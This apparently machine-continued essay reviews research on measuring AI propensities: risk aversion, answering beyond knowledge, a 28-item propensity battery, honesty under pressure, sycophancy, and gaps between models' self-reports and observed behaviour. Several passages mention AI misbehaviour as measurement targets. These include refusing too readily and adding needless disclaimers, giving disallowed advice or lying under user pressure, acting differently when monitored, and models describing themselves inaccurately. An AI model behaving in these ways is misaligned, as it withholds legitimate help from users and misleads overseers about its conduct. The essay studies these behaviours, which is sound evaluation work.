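An evaluator could avoid the seven-level rubric by varying one incentive. Suppose a system chooses repeatedly between a sure $100 and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. If it takes the gamble half the time when the prize is $260, the gamble pays $130 on average, so the evaluator can express the system's risk aversion as a $30 premium over the sure amount. The evaluator could repeat the trials with and without signs of monitoring. The result would apply only to gambles of this kind until someone checked it against, say, the system's choice of investments.

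### Do propensities improve prediction?

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* tests whether considering propensities as well as capabilities improves predictions of a model's performance. It uses 360 questions about short passages. Half can't be answered from the passage, and the correct response to those is to say so. A separate predictor for each combination of model and instruction estimated which questions the model would get right. The three instructions concerned ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give answers beyond one's knowledge. Some predictors used only ADeLe's 18 demand ratings for each question, while others also used the question's propensity intervals.

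Adding the intervals raised accuracy by about 0.02, to roughly 0.69, on the same measure that Zhou and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.50. The paper also tested six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity. When the predictors had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the intervals added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Prediction was hardest when the whole benchmark was new, and there the intervals added 0.019, a small but probably real gain, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models.

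This doesn't test the propensity scores, though, because the predictors use the intervals rated for the questions, not the θ estimated for the model. Each predictor serves one model under one instruction, so the model's propensity is constant and can't help separate the questions the model passes from those it fails. In the 360-question test, the ultracrepidarianism interval may help simply by indicating which questions have no answer. A direct test would estimate θ from the specially written questions, use it in the formula to predict success rates on the passages, and check those predictions.

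### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method from four propensities to 28. The 28 include risk aversion, impatience for rewards, needs such as the need for power, the Big Five personality traits, social tendencies such as cooperativeness and Machiavellianism, and ten values such as tradition and security. Experts wrote a rubric for each propensity, and GPT-4o then wrote 8,376 items, set in situations such as financial advice and cybersecurity.

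Each item states a goal and offers three options. One serves the goal, one reflects the bias but works against the goal, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason. In an example from the cooperativeness rubric, a partner department has failed an audit and asks the system to sign a statement that it helped to manage the project. Signing would trigger an investigation, and the system's own department would lose its budget. The goal is to protect that department, so the right answer is to refuse, and only a strongly over-cooperative system is expected to sign.

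GPT-4o recorded the interval it had aimed at for each item, and a later model, GPT-5.1, then rated the interval without seeing that record. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of items, ranging from 62 per cent for cooperativeness to 6 per cent for psychopathy. Both limits were within one level for 83.2 per cent of items. This figure is less impressive than it looks because the items use only six different intervals, in equal numbers, and a rater who answered "−2 to +2" every time would reach 67 per cent.

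The rubrics may cause some of the disagreement. The risk-aversion rubric gives certain tasks an upper limit of +2, which elsewhere in the method means the last level at which a system still succeeds. But according to the same rubric, a system fails those tasks once its bias reaches +2.

Romero and colleagues say that this comparison checks only internal consistency, since nobody knows the right intervals. They did not estimate the propensities of any AI system. They designed each item to be sensitive to only one propensity but did not test this, because they rated each item only with the rubric for its own propensity. For example, a system might refuse to sign the audit statement because it avoids risk or won't sign something untrue, whatever its attitude to cooperation.

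The stated goals limit what the battery can detect. A system that strongly favours cooperation but has an even stronger tendency to follow stated goals would pass every item and appear neutral. Its preference might show only when a user leaves the goal vague, as users often do.

### Honesty and the wrong behaviour

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their approach with a propensity for "giving honest answers" under social or practical pressure. They propose varying how far the user justifies a request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. However, they would record whether the system gives disallowed how-to advice, which is different from whether it answers honestly. Four possible replies to a request for dangerous instructions show the difference.

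| Reply | Honest? | Gives disallowed advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An open refusal | Yes | No |
| A false claim not to know how | No | No |
| Correct instructions with a false assurance that they are safe | No | Yes |

Suppose an evaluator holds the model fixed, randomly varies whether the user shows signs of urgency, and finds that the rate of disallowed advice rises from 2 to 20 per cent when the user seems desperate. The evaluator has hypothesised a relevant circumstance, specified it without using the results, and shown that it affects the model's behaviour. This is good evidence of a disposition to break rules under pressure. It is not evidence about honesty, because the model could have given the same disallowed advice whether or not its replies were truthful.

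The example shows that an evaluator can follow all the critics' steps and still measure the wrong thing. The steps mostly concern the circumstances, but the recorded behaviour must also manifest the disposition in question. For fragility, the relevant behaviour is obviously breaking. Voudouris and colleagues do discuss this kind of validity when they criticise benchmarks, and they describe the illustration as a toy, so the slip is easy to repair. An evaluator could find factual questions that a model reliably answers correctly under neutral conditions, add a user who badly wants a different answer, and record whether the model's answer changes. The evaluator would still have to distinguish lying from a real change of judgment.

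### Machine dispositions and human traits

*Machine Psychometrics* allows many such "latent dispositions" to be inferred from behaviour without any claim about a system's inner nature. For instance, a tester could measure suggestibility by checking whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

One of the methods it recommends, signal detection theory, can separate a capability from a propensity. Suppose two models each face 100 questions that have answers and 100 that don't. The first attempts 90 of the answerable questions and 50 of the others, and the second attempts 50 and 10. Both correctly decide whether to answer in 140 of the 200 cases. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, they are also equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart, with a sensitivity of 1.28. They differ only in how much evidence they need before they answer. The first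 model is more prone to answering beyond what it knows, but this difference can't be seen by counting correct decisions.

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) are much more sceptical. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, they call it an "ontological error" to read a language model's results on human tests as evidence of human-like traits. They compare it to using a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse.

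Their main statistical argument concerns measurement invariance. A personality test can compare two groups only if members with the same level of a trait would give the same pattern of answers, whichever group they belong to. Language models can fail this condition in simple ways. A model that strongly agrees with every statement will agree both that it is outgoing and that it is quiet. The test scores these answers as 5 and 1, which average 3. Human averages on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model will seem to have a normal personality.

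The argument shows that a human scale may not mean the same thing for a model, but it doesn't show that models have no stable propensities. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove models lack personality, and they want researchers to look for traits on which models really differ. *Machine Psychometrics* also warns against reusing human questionnaires unchanged, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They differ mainly over how much evidence a trait needs before anyone uses it to describe a model. Sühr and colleagues want theories that make risky predictions, because many explanations can fit the same pattern of answers.

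They have the better argument on this point. A researcher can decline to say whether a model has feelings, but calling its suggestibility a disposition is still a claim about what it would do in new circumstances, and that claim needs evidence. The same objection applies to the battery of 28 propensities. Its items require systems to choose actions rather than describe themselves, but it adopts human constructs such as neuroticism before anyone has shown that models differ in them.

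### Questionnaire scores and conduct

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether personality scores predict what models do. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, followed by tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the risk task, a model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma and was then given the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

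About 24 per cent of the relations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52 per cent of those were in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Prompting the models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on sycophancy. However, one large model, Qwen3 235B, matched the human directions in 82 per cent of cases. Romero and colleagues, by contrast, cite earlier work in which artificial personality types carried over to later tasks.

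These results are strong evidence against applying human theories to models, but weaker evidence against using the scores for prediction. If a model consistently takes fewer risks when it reports more extraversion, its extraversion score still predicts its risk-taking, even though the relation is the reverse of the one in humans. Han and colleagues also measured honesty by how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. This measure is useful, but a sincere model can be overconfident, so a poor score does not necessarily indicate dishonesty.

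Questionnaires written for AI might do better. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about tendencies such as refusing too readily and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 items that asked for ratings gave five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were almost the same in both halves of the data. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of these for the same five tendencies.

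Across the five factors, the average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was only 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so errors in them can't explain the low average. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other tendency, yet its correlation with the questionnaire was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that figure is uncertain, and the verbosity score hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

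Three language models also rated the replies. For responsiveness, their ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.53, while the human ratings correlated at only 0.18. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it is a reason to include people when validating such a test, because a check that used only AI judges could have been misleading.

The questionnaire scores were so stable that they probably measure something. They may measure the model's disposition to describe itself in a certain way when asked, which developers could have instilled in training without changing how the model treats ordinary requests. The evaluator's mistake would then be mislabeling the disposition, as in the honesty illustration.

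Contreras also found that models ranked quite differently when the items described a scenario and offered four possible responses. For the same tendencies, the correlation between the two kinds of item averaged −0.07. The 28-propensity battery also uses scenarios with options, so someone will have to compare the choices systems make there with what the same systems do when they actually handle money or share data.
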